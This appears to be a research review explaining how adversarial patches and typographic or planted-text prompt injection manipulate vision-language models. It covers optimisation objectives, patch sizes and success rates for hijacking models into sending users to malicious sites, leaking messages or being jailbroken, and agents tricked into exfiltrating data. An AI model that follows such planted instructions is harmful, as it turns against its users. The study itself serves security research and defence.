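# Adversarial patches and prompt injection against vision-language models

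## What is a vision-language model, and where can an attacker reach it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text as output. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and receipts, inspect medical scans and run software agents that work from screenshots. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all accept images. An attacker who controls part of the input can distort the answer in two main ways. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to push the model towards a wrong answer and placed in one region of the image. Prompt injection plants words in the input that the model treats as evidence or follows as an instruction. Either attack can make the model write abuse aimed at the user, give a false answer that suits the attacker, or describe things that are not in the image.

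### From pixels to an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) reduces almost every vision-language model to three steps: encode the raw input as vectors (lists of numbers), reason over those vectors, and decode the result into an output. LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example. It joins the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, to an existing language model, Vicuna. One of LLaVA's training examples is a photograph of people loading luggage into a car in an underground garage, with a question about the type of vehicle and the correct answer, a black sport utility vehicle.

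The encoder cuts the photograph into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a vector. (The technical literature also calls these squares "patches", but they are unrelated to adversarial patches.) At LLaVA's resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, with squares 14 pixels wide, that makes 256 vectors. The encoder then mixes information between the vectors over many layers, so the vector for a square of bumper also ends up with information about the car around it. This mixing also means that a pattern in one corner of the picture can affect the vectors for the rest.

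Vicuna cannot use these vectors as they stand, because it works on vectors of a different length, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Liu and colleagues therefore trained a matrix W to convert them:

H = W · Z

Here Z is the encoder's output and H is a row of "visual tokens", each a vector of the same length as the vector for a word. The visual tokens and the question's tokens are then joined in a single sequence. During training, the image came before or after the question at random, so their order carries no information.

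From this point on the system is an ordinary language model. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. For an answer made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is a product:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × p(x₃ | image, question, x₁, x₂) × …

The image appears in every factor, so a change to the pixels can affect each word both directly and through the words generated before it. For example, a model that has begun by naming a toaster will tend to keep writing about toasters.

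Later open models keep this design. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, places image vectors in the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". Its successor has the same three modules, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In both models, a small network merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. In Qwen3-VL, features from three depths of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model. Qwen3.5 also inserts its visual tokens into the stream of language tokens, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains. DeepMind's Flamingo instead kept the image out of the sequence and connected it to the language model through extra attention layers. The makers of the leading commercial models have not published their designs.

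Nothing in the joint sequence reliably records who supplied each part. Position codes can indicate where in the picture a visual token came from, and chat applications label each message with a role, such as "user" or "tool". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models ought to behave, bases a chain of command on those labels. Images, quoted text and tool outputs are at the bottom, and an instruction inside them has authority only if someone higher in the chain has granted it. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully meet this goal. Role labels also don't identify who created the content inside a message. A user may upload a photograph of a street in which a stranger painted the sign on the wall.

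*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that language models identify who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a language model does not distinguish data from instructions at all and only predicts the next token. Developers also can't simply have the model ignore all text in images, because users have good reasons to send it. *Cure or Poison?* (2025), for example, supplied each question only as text printed in a white strip under the picture, much as a student might send a photo of a worksheet.

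### Where an outsider can get in

An attacker has the finest control when supplying the image file. Someone who posts a picture online or emails it can set the value of every pixel and make changes too faint for a person to notice, although compression or resizing may spoil them. An attacker can also place a sticker or sign in front of the camera. This gives less control, because light, distance and the lens all affect how the object appears in the image, but it does not require touching anyone else's computer. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers this kind of attack, using readable text placed in the surroundings.

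The user normally writes the typed prompt, but an outsider can get text into it by persuading the user to paste in a passage from elsewhere, or through an application that builds its prompt from several pieces, some of them from strangers. Retrieved material gives attackers more opportunity, because an assistant that searches the web or opens an attachment brings in text that neither the user nor the developer has read. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. This is usually called *indirect* prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the system. Web pages and CVs can also contain pictures, so a retrieved document can deliver an adversarial patch as easily as a written instruction.

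### Two routes, and the text that lies between them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by optimisation, that makes a model give a wrong or chosen output. A full-image perturbation may change every pixel, but only by a small amount, usually written ε. A patch changes only one region of the image, but can change the pixels there by any amount. Neither pattern needs to mean anything to a person. Prompt injection does depend on meaning, because the planted words work through the model's ability to process language.

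An attacker can put readable text inside an image. Like a patch, the text enters through the pixels and often occupies one region, but it works through its meaning and requires no optimisation. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The text may be a false label, such as "pizza" on a picture of a dog, or an instruction. A false label can mislead even a network that doesn't follow instructions, while an instruction works only on a model that has learned to follow them.

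These ideas arose separately. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues placed a printed sticker on a table beside a banana. The sticker changed the output of VGG16, an image classifier (a network that picks a label from a fixed list), from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues showed that plain words could mislead CLIP in a similar way. A picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" laid over it eight times scored 95.5% for iPod and 0.2% for meerkat, and the news site The Decoder described a case in which a handwritten note made CLIP label an apple as an iPod. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the indirect form, with demonstrations on real systems including Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. VGG16 and CLIP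 do not write sentences, so the early image results do not by themselves establish much about VLMs. But LLaVA processes images through CLIP's encoder, so a weakness in that encoder can affect everything that depends on its output.

"Visual prompt injection", or just "prompt injection", has since come to mean either an optimised pattern or legible words. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) uses the term for an optimised change to the pixels, while *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses it for text written into a photograph. A filter that looks for written words might catch the text but would miss the optimised change, so a success rate for "prompt injection" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers tested.

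### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to a pixel would alter the output. A black-box attacker has neither. Published work tends to use "black-box" both for attackers who can query the model and adjust the attack according to its replies, and for attackers with no access, who must prepare an image on another model and hope that it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues tested the second, harder case by making a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth.

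*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey of peer-reviewed work by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), describes an intermediate level of access called gray-box, in which the attacker knows some component of the model, often the image encoder, but not the rest. This is a realistic worry because developers reuse components. Liu and colleagues left CLIP's encoder unchanged throughout LLaVA's training, and a company that built a closed product in the same way would be running an encoder that anyone can download. Of the 65 studies tabulated in the survey, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, while 9 mix several levels. Access matters much more to an attacker computing a patch than to one who only has to write a sentence.

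Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so the attacker looks for the change that maximizes the output's distance from the correct answer. A targeted attack has to produce an output that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "toaster", so the attacker looks for the change that minimizes the output's distance from that text.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack reaches its stated goal, so it depends on the goal and the test conditions. Brown and colleagues calculated each of their rates from 400 randomly chosen images, with the patch at a random place in each. As a control, they used an ordinary picture of a toaster, which did much worse than the patches. They contrast their results with those of Su and colleagues, who fooled a classifier on most images by changing a single pixel out of 1,024.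 The one-pixel attack is not necessarily stronger, because Su and colleagues had access to the model, fitted the change to each picture and accepted any wrong label, while the patch had to work against any background and produce one particular label.

VLMs add a further complication because their output is free text, so someone has to decide whether an answer counts as a hit. A rule that looks for an exact phrase will give a different hit rate from a human judge who accepts paraphrases on the same answers.

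### Injection and jailbreaking

In prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user, whereas in jailbreaking the user tries to make the model produce something the developer's rules forbid. The same doctored image can be used for either. A person who uploads it to get forbidden help is jailbreaking the model. If a stranger posts it on a website and an unsuspecting visitor asks a VLM to describe it, the visitor is the victim of prompt injection.

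In their survey, Jain and colleagues count 21 studies of attacks on safety rules and, separately, 14 of attacks on control and instruction-following. A further 20 concern integrity, their term for the correctness of the answer, and most patches that make a model misdescribe an image belong in this group. They acknowledge that many attacks serve more than one purpose. The distinction still affects how to interpret results, because jailbreak experiments commonly begin with a harmful request. A high success rate in one of them therefore does not show how often a person with an innocent question would receive harmful text.

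### Three kinds of bad output

Toxic output is abusive or harmful text, such as an insult about the baking when a user asks for a caption to a photograph of a birthday cake. Misleading output is a false answer that serves the attacker. For example, a seller might place a printed label in the photograph of a plated ring so that a shopping assistant tells the buyer the ring is solid gold. Hallucinated output has no basis in the image, whether or not anyone intended it. When Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA whether a fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt, it said yes, although the fridge held only yogurt and, separately, strawberries.

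The categories overlap because they rest on different kinds of evidence. A reader can often recognise toxic text without looking at the image. Judging an answer misleading requires knowing the truth and having some idea of who gains from the error. Judging it hallucinated requires comparing it with the image, which gives a less clear result for typographic attacks. A VLM that calls a labelled apple an iPod is wrong, but the word "iPod" does appear in the image. The model gave the yogurt answer without being attacked, so a study that attributes hallucinations to a patch also needs a count of the errors the same model makes on clean images.

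## How does an adversarial patch change what the model writes?

An adversarial patch shifts the probabilities that a vision-language model computes for its next token. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* shows this on PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. Given a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, the model originally answered "stop". NVIDIA's engineers repeatedly altered the pixels to raise the model's score for the token "go" relative to "stop". At an early step, "stop" scored 13.1 and "go" scored 11.8. By the last step, "go" scored 13.7 and "stop" scored 5.6, and the model wrote "go". The same method also produced "eject", which a developer who had planned for only two answers might not be ready to handle.

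### The objective

An attacker who wants an answer of several tokens writes it out and searches for pixels that maximise the product of its token probabilities. In practice, researchers minimise a *loss*, the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term per token. They compute each term as if the model had already written the earlier tokens of the target answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Hijacking* that following the model's own token-by-token generation instead would require far too much computation.

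The attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask, and a pattern fitted to one question may fail on the next. Researchers deal with this by adding up the loss over many questions. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, state the objective for images in general. For a patch it becomes:

Δ* = argmin over Δ of Σ L( M(v ⊕ Δ, q), y(q) ), summed over all questions q in a set Q

Here v is a photograph, Δ is the patch, and v ⊕ Δ is the photograph with the patch pasted in. M is the model, y(q) is the text the attacker wants in reply to question q, and L is the loss. An attacker who wants one fixed reply to every question uses the same y(q) for all of them. To make a patch that works on any picture, the attacker also sums the loss over many photographs.

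Optimising a patch is much like ordinary training, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the pixels change. It also shares training's main weakness, which is that a patch can fit the examples used to make it and fail on new ones. A success rate therefore means little unless the researchers tested the patch on questions, and preferably pictures, that they had not used to optimise it.

### Matching an image or matching a text

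An attacker can also target an earlier stage, the vectors the image encoder produces. The attacker picks a target picture and alters the input image until the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for both. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses this to make a VLM describe a military tank as an ambulance. The attacker needs the encoder but not the language model, which also makes the computation faster.

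The language model then works normally, but with false information about the image. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a patch for infrared images left answers fluent but often wrong about the subject, action or relation between objects. Accuracy fell on LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which connect images to language in different ways. This suggests that the patch corrupted the visual features rather than any one language model.

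Matching another image can only make the model report a different scene. Bailey and colleagues also wanted an image to make the model behave as though it had received a written order, such as to answer every question as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried to give an image the same vectors as a written order, without success, and Bailey and colleagues also failed in informal tests. Both attempts failed because of the modality gap, which means that the vectors for images and for text lie in separate regions. Changing the pixels did not bring an image close enough to a sentence to affect the model's behaviour much.

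Bailey and colleagues matched the model's outputs instead. They took the next-token probabilities the model gave with the instruction in its prompt, and optimised an image to produce the same probabilities without the instruction. Probabilities carry more information than the finished words. If a user asks for the capital of the United States, a false claim about the Eiffel Tower in the prompt will not change the answer, but it may slightly change the probabilities behind the answer, and the optimisation can use that difference.

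### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

An attacker can raise or lower each colour value in an image by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, and the gradient shows which direction lowers the loss. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, and the attacker can adjust them all at once. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because a gradient computed for the word "cat" points to a nearby place in vector space where there is usually no word.

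*GhostPrompt* (2026) describes two ways around this. One is a greedy search that tries many combinations of tokens and keeps the best, which takes a lot of computation. The other replaces each token with a weighted mixture of tokens. A mixture has a gradient, but the attacker has to turn it back into real tokens at the end.

Images may also have more influence on the output than text to begin with. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that adding random noise to images changed the output probabilities more than replacing words in prompts with synonyms. This is weak evidence, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of the two changes. They also prove, for the first output token and under an assumption about the text encoder, that the change a model is guaranteed to tolerate is smaller for images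 than for text. This does not establish that the model's actual tolerance is smaller for images.

Wang, Liu and colleagues came closer to finding the cause by optimising a text prompt directly as vectors that didn't have to match real tokens. Even a basic gradient method then produced the exact target reply in every trial with the original image, and in 91% of trials with unrelated images. Text therefore also seems easy to optimise when it is continuous. However, a chat user can upload an image with slightly altered colours but can't type in such vectors.

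### Few pixels or small changes

A full-image perturbation with ε = 8/255 changes each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 256, which people rarely notice. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels in a 224 by 224 image covers only 7% of the pixels, but it can set their colour values to any level. People will see the patch, although they may take it for a sticker or an advertisement.

The full-image limit suits an attacker who supplies the image file and needs to escape notice, while the patch limit suits one who, for example, buys a banner advert on the user's screen. NVIDIA adds that invisibility may not matter if an automatic system processes the image and no person looks at it.

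Some recent work applies both limits. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) and *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) call their attacks patches but also restrict how far each pixel may change. These patches are harder to see than a sticker, and the results are weak evidence about patches that can use any colour.

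A patch also has to keep working when its surroundings change. NVIDIA's engineers optimised one on a white square in the traffic-light picture, to imitate a sticker, and found such patches too brittle for real use. They stop working if the placement is not exact to the pixel, or if the light or the camera noise changes. The usual remedy is to average the loss over many randomly altered copies of the scene, with the patch's position, angle or lighting changed. A pattern that depends on one exact alignment does badly on most of the copies, so the optimisation favours patterns that work on all of them, which are harder to find.

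### Patch sizes and success rates in *Image Hijacks*

Bailey and colleagues measured how much harder. They used a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a language model from Meta with safety training, and had full access to its weights. They set the model four goals:

- to write one fixed sentence sending the user to a malicious website;
- to copy the user's own message into a command that would email it to the attacker;
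- to comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking);
- to answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

For the first two goals, they drew on 52,000 everyday instructions and tested on others they had held back, using 1,000 of these to test the fixed sentence. They counted a fixed-sentence test as a success only if the entire output matched the sentence. For jailbreaking, they judged the replies to 100 requests by hand. The table gives their success rates on the first three goals, with a dash for tests they did not run.

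| Limit on the attacker | Fixed sentence | Copying the message | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, ε = 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Full image, ε = 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Full image, ε = 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Full image, ε = 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Full image, ε = 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Fixed patch, 100 px (20% of the image) | 100% | 92% | – |
| Fixed patch, 80 px (13%) | 100% | 79% | – |
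| Fixed patch, 60 px (7%) | 95% | 4% | – |
| Fixed patch, 40 px (3%) | 0% | 0% | – |
| Moving patch, 200 px (80%) | 99% | 36% | – |
| Moving patch, 160 px (51%) | 98% | 0% | – |
| Moving patch, 120 px (29%) | 0% | 0% | – |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Optimised text | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

The success rate drops suddenly as the patch shrinks. A fixed patch of 60 by 60 pixels forced the sentence in 95% of trials, and one of 40 by 40 in none. Full-image perturbations show a similar jump between ε = 2/255 and 4/255. Part of the reason is probably the scoring. An exact match requires every token to be correct, so a modest gain in control over single tokens can raise the success rate sharply. If the target has 20 tokens and each has an 80% chance of being correct, the whole sentence appears about 1% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, it appears 82% of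 the time.

The threshold also depends on the goal, so 60 pixels is not a general minimum size for a working patch. At that size, patches nearly always made the model write the fixed sentence, but made it copy the user's message in only 4% of trials. Copying is harder because the correct output is different for every user. The zeros mean only that this method found no working patch in the computing time allowed, which was at most 12 hours on one graphics processor for the fixed sentence.

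Patches that could appear anywhere in the picture had to be much larger, and needed 160 by 160 pixels to reach a 98% success rate. This version of the attack is impractical because a patch that size hides half the photograph, leaving the user little to ask about. The larger size is probably necessary because the encoder divides the picture into a fixed grid, so moving a patch by a few pixels changes the contents of every square it touches. These patches also developed recognisable objects and text-like shapes.

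### Optimised text as a comparison

The last row of the table comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that searches for a string of tokens to add to the user's message. It made the model write the fixed sentence in 13.5% of trials, compared with 94% or more for images with ε of at least 4/255. On jailbreaks it succeeded in 82% of trials, which was better than images at 4/255 but below the 90–92% for images with ε between 8/255 and 32/255. Images had a much larger advantage when the attack required exact wording than when any cooperative answer counted as a success.

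The gap on the fixed sentence is partly due to the scoring. Most replies to the text attack contained the sentence but did not count as matches because stray tokens followed it. The text attack may also have had less input to control. Bailey and colleagues gave it 32 tokens and say that LLaVA uses the same number for an image, but LLaVA's encoder makes 256 vectors at this resolution. However, the text could be any gibberish, while the images had to stay close to an ordinary photograph.

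Allowing larger pixel changes did not always make the images more effective either, and the jailbreak rate fell to 64% when there was no limit. Bailey and colleagues suspect that these images were fitted too closely to the opening words of a cooperative reply, and that the model produced those words but then failed to answer the request.

A written instruction was more effective than an optimised image at making the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The instruction worked on all 20 test questions. The best image, with no limit on its pixels, worked on 85%, but the rate fell to 40% at ε = 32/255 and 5% at ε = 8/255. When the image worked, the model also applied the false location to related questions. For example, it named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

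None of the images worked on a model that wasn't used to make them. Images made on LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, and vice versa. An image optimised on both LLaVA and InstructBLIP succeeded in 99.8% of trials on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but in none on BLIP-2. The image did lower the loss on BLIP-2 from about 5 to between 3 and 4, but not enough to produce the sentence.

Bailey and colleagues also tried simple defences, adding random noise and compressing the image as a JPEG. The moving patches still worked under high levels of both. Among full-image perturbations, those with a larger ε were more robust to noise. The researchers had not optimised any of these images to resist noise or compression, so an attacker who expected these defences could probably do better.

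### One patch for every picture, using only the model's replies

*Image Hijacks* varied the question but not the background picture, and it relied on gradients, which a company with a closed model would not provide. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) removed both limits in *Pandora's Box*. They pasted a single patch, 64 pixels wide, in the same place on every picture, and could see only the text that the model wrote. They estimated how to adjust the patch by making small random changes to it and checking which ones brought the replies closer to the target, with a budget of 70,000 queries. They tested LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2 on classifying images, captioning them and answering questions about them.

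With "Unknown" as the target reply, the patch raised the average score from 0.42–0.48 on clean images to 0.81–0.87. The score measures how similar the reply is to the target, as rated by a separate language encoder. It is not a success rate, because ordinary replies unrelated to the target already score above 0.4, and an average does not show how many replies the patch changed completely. Liu, Yang and colleagues give success rates for one comparison, on OpenFlamingo. Their patch succeeded in 69% of trials overall, ranging from 51% for captions to 84% for questions. CroPA, an earlier attack with full access to the model, had reached 65%.

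The score fell gradually as the patch shrank, from 0.84 at 64 pixels to 0.80 at 48 and 0.74 at 32. This is consistent with the sharp threshold in *Image Hijacks*, because near misses still raise a similarity score. The score also varied with the target text. "I cannot answer", which a VLM might well write anyway, scored 0.84, while a hostile sentence about hating people scored 0.72. Randomly rotating the images lowered the score for "Unknown" only from 0.84 to 0.79.

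Ai and colleagues fitted a separate pattern to each picture and could see only the model's replies. They divided the image into 49 regions and altered at most four, with a perturbation limit of ε = 16/255. Altering one region gave similarity scores of 0.63 to 0.68, and altering four gave 0.80 to 0.88. Using the same pattern on every picture worked less well, because the regions that most affect the model's output differ from one image to the next.

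They also tested noise over the whole image. At the same ε, it took about twice as many queries and did worse than noise confined to these regions. It caught up only at ε = 64/255, which is plainly visible. In *Image Hijacks*, by contrast, changes of 4/255 over the whole image were enough. The difference is probably that *Image Hijacks* used gradients, which show the attacker how to adjust each extra pixel usefully, while a search without gradients takes longer with every pixel added.

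The attack scored 0.81 on Qwen2-VL, 0.80 on InternVL, 0.77 on Claude 3.5 and 0.76 on GPT-4V. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the last two with much stronger models. The reported figure of about 150 queries per image is hard to reconcile with the description of the method, which allows up to 20,000 for a single region. The scores therefore show that a patient attacker can influence closed models, but the number of queries needed is unclear.

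### Smaller patches and newer models

Attackers with full access to a model have succeeded by altering much less than 7% of the image. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) attacked BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, by altering 7 of the 577 squares into which its encoder divides an image, or about 1.2%. The same alterations produced chosen captions on 94–96% of new images. Altering three squares produced "balloon" 78% of the time and "dough" 24% of the time, while altering seven raised these rates to 92% and 86%. When Parekh scattered the changes across the image instead, a similar success rate required altering 25–35% of its pixels.

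This task is easier than the one in *Image Hijacks* because BLIP was writing a short caption, so the attack did not have to work for many different questions. The altered squares also lined up exactly with the encoder's grid. In one of Parekh's examples, the target was "bottle" and the caption described a person on a motorcycle with a bottle, so the rest of the sentence seems to have been free to vary.

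*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found another sharp threshold in OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Patches covering at most 1% of the image had modest success, while those covering 2% succeeded 77% of the time and those covering 5% succeeded 99% of the time. Results varied most between runs at patch sizes of around 2–3%, and larger patches worked consistently.

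Aichberger and colleagues tested patches on agents that operate a computer from screenshots, built on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models. The patch covered about one-seventh of the screen, as part of a desktop background or as a picture in a social media post. An attack succeeded only if the model reproduced every token of a short target program, which was 33 or 52 tokens long. A patch optimised on one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair and often worked with other requests. It never worked on a new screenshot, even though it stayed in the same place and only the icons or posts around it changed.

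Aichberger and colleagues optimised a patch over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, and it also worked on new requests and screenshots. It succeeded in every trial when the model always chose its most probable token, and in 75–90% when the model picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. They also made one patch that worked on three Llama models, but it failed on a fourth that they had left out of the optimisation. As in *Image Hijacks*, a patch worked across the kinds of variation included in its optimisation, but often not across others.

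Full-image perturbations show the same dependence. Wang, Wang and colleagues made LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL write an exact chosen text in about 90% of trials, using changes too small to notice. They optimised each image for a particular question. When Wang, Liu and colleagues re-tested the method, it succeeded on the original question in 94% of trials on InternVL-2.5 and 86% on Qwen2.5-VL, but on unrelated questions in fewer than 1% on both.

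Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. During optimisation, the words of the reply drew increasingly on the visual tokens and less on the question. This pattern persisted when the attack carried over to a new question and broke down when the attack failed. They then added a term to the loss that directly rewards attention to the image. The attack with this term succeeded on unrelated questions in 96% of trials on InternVL-2.5 and in 65–67% on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL.

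In a separate test on InternVL-2.5, removing the attention term cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14%, so the effect was not just a by-product of a stronger attack. *Image Hijacks* had achieved similar reliability without such a term by optimising over thousands of questions. With either method, the attacker has to make the image outweigh whatever the user typed, which becomes harder as the target text gets longer. When the targets were random strings of words, the new attack succeeded on the original question more than 90% of the time up to 60 words, and less often beyond that.

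## How do injected words take over the answer?

Injected words can take over the answer because developers deliberately train models to follow instructions. They show a language model many requests, each with a good response, and adjust its weights until it responds to a request by carrying it out. LLaVA's training used the same method with pictures. After this training, a request anywhere in the model's context makes compliant tokens more probable. These examples do little to teach the model that some requests come from people with no right to make them.

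### Why role labels do not settle who is speaking

Developers have tried to fill this gap by training models to give each role a different authority. Ye and colleagues point out that a model trained this way might resist a planted instruction for either of two reasons. It may represent the text as tool output and give it no authority, whatever the wording. Or it may refuse the text because it matches attacks from its training, such as requests for password files, which stops working when the attacker finds new wording. They think current models rely mostly on matching, because people who attack them by hand often have success rates near 100%, even against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks.

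To find out how models represent the source of a text, researchers placed identical web passages in five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same in every role, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on the activations, yet it responded to style. When text written like a user's message was labeled as tool output, the classifier gave tool output a probability of only 9–20%. In a sample conversation about gardening, passages written like private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every passage was labeled as user text.

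Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 trials in which planted text told an agent to send private data to a stranger. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials where the classifier measured the least confusion about the source, and in 70% where it measured the most. Some other property of the wording could have raised both the confusion and the success rate. A rewording experiment gives better evidence of a cause. Models complied with harmful requests in 61% of trials when the text imitated a model's own reasoning, and in 10% when the same arguments were rewritten in a neutral style.

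These experiments used text, whereas words in a picture reach the language model as visual tokens. The same confusion may explain why models follow instructions written in images, but for now that is an analogy.

### Four ways to deliver the words

An outsider can get text into the typed prompt through a template, because people copy ready-made prompts from websites, add their own picture and may not examine every word. *GhostPrompt*, published in July 2026, tests this with one piece of learned text meant to produce a chosen reply whatever picture the user adds. Its developers had full access to the models. The text succeeded in up to 64% of trials on MiniGPT-4, compared with 40–47% for the best earlier text attacks, but in only about a third of trials on LLaVA-1.5. In some trials the target reply was "Yes", which a model often answers without any attack. The text also produced "I'm sorry",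 a much less likely reply to a question about a picture, in 62% of trials on MiniGPT-4.

Published examples of the learned text are mostly strings of unrelated words, so it resembles an adversarial patch more than a written instruction. It also seems to reduce the influence of the picture. With the ordinary template, the model's internal state at the first word of its reply varied from picture to picture, but with the learned text the states formed a tight cluster. In the attention experiments on hijacking images, by contrast, the picture outweighed the user's question. *GhostPrompt* had limited success on models with very different designs and on commercial ones.

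An attacker can write plain-language commands in a retrieved document, but these alone now often fail. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page containing a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The command worked in 26% of trials on the small open model gpt-oss-20b and in 0–2% on every other model. When they added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70% on all of them. This suggests the models had resisted the plain command because it was familiar, not because they reliably tracked who was speaking.

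In those trials the command was hidden in the page. A person checking a page can miss text that the browser doesn't visibly display, but software that extracts the words may still pick it up. Pictures can hide words too. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made written instructions nearly invisible to people by fading them or blending them into the background. Most VLMs still copied them out accurately when asked. Fading does make an instruction less effective. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an instruction at a quarter of full opacity changed the answer in 49% of trials, compared with 90% at full opacity.

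An attacker can also leave the words visible, and people may take them for an ordinary label or sign. Visible words can change an answer in two ways. In the label effect, the model names the word instead of the object. In the command effect, it follows the words as instructions.

### When the model names the word

CLIP showed the label effect when it misclassified the apple with a handwritten "iPod" note. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such errors are, using 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or short phrase. One shows a clock with the word "taxi". Nine people took the pictures on their own phones in homes, shops and streets. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including some that matter for driving, such as "pedestrian".

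Westerhoff and colleagues also made two edited copies of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's colour and one with the handwriting replaced by digital type. The object, lighting and note are the same in all three versions, so a difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

They first tested 99 CLIP-style models. Each model converted the picture and two labels, the object's name and the written word, into vectors, then chose the label whose vector was closest to the picture's. Random guessing would score 50%. With the writing covered, the models nearly always chose the object's name. Handwriting lowered their accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and digital type by 36. The accuracy of the OpenAI encoder inside the LLaVA models they tested fell from 99% to 34%, so it chose the written word for about two photographs in three.

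One encoder design scored anywhere from 68% to 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on its training data. It scored 89% after training on a large unfiltered collection of web images, but 71% when developers had used CLIP to keep only the pictures that matched their captions well. This is probably because CLIP rates a picture with its caption printed on it as a good match. A filter based on CLIP would therefore keep many such pictures, and a model trained on them would learn to rely on printed words. The datasets also differ in size, so their content may not explain the whole range.

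Differences between architectures were smaller. When trained on the same data, SigLIP, a later alternative to CLIP, averaged 76% and CLIP averaged 69%. Among OpenAI's own models, those that divide the picture into squares averaged 44%, compared with 36% for an older convolutional design. Encoders with smaller squares tended to do worse, perhaps because they capture handwriting in more detail. But the largest encoder with 14-pixel squares scored 71%, better than one with 16-pixel squares. Accuracy had no noticeable relation to the number of parameters, but it fell further when the notes were larger.

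Westerhoff and colleagues asked models that write text whether each picture showed the object or the thing named on the note. Offering the wrong word as an option probably makes errors more likely than an open question would. LLaVA-1.6 scored 58% with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 85% with 34 billion. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91% and GPT-4o 97%. Handwritten and digital text gave the same result on about four in five photographs, which supports using digitally added text in other experiments.

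All three LLaVA models use the encoder that scored 34% by itself. The encoder's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify most of the objects, and the largest language model used it best. Size doesn't guarantee a high score, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored only 71%. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that had done better on the sticky notes and kept the language model and training the same. The new model was not clearly more robust, and its general performance fell.

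### When the model does what the words say

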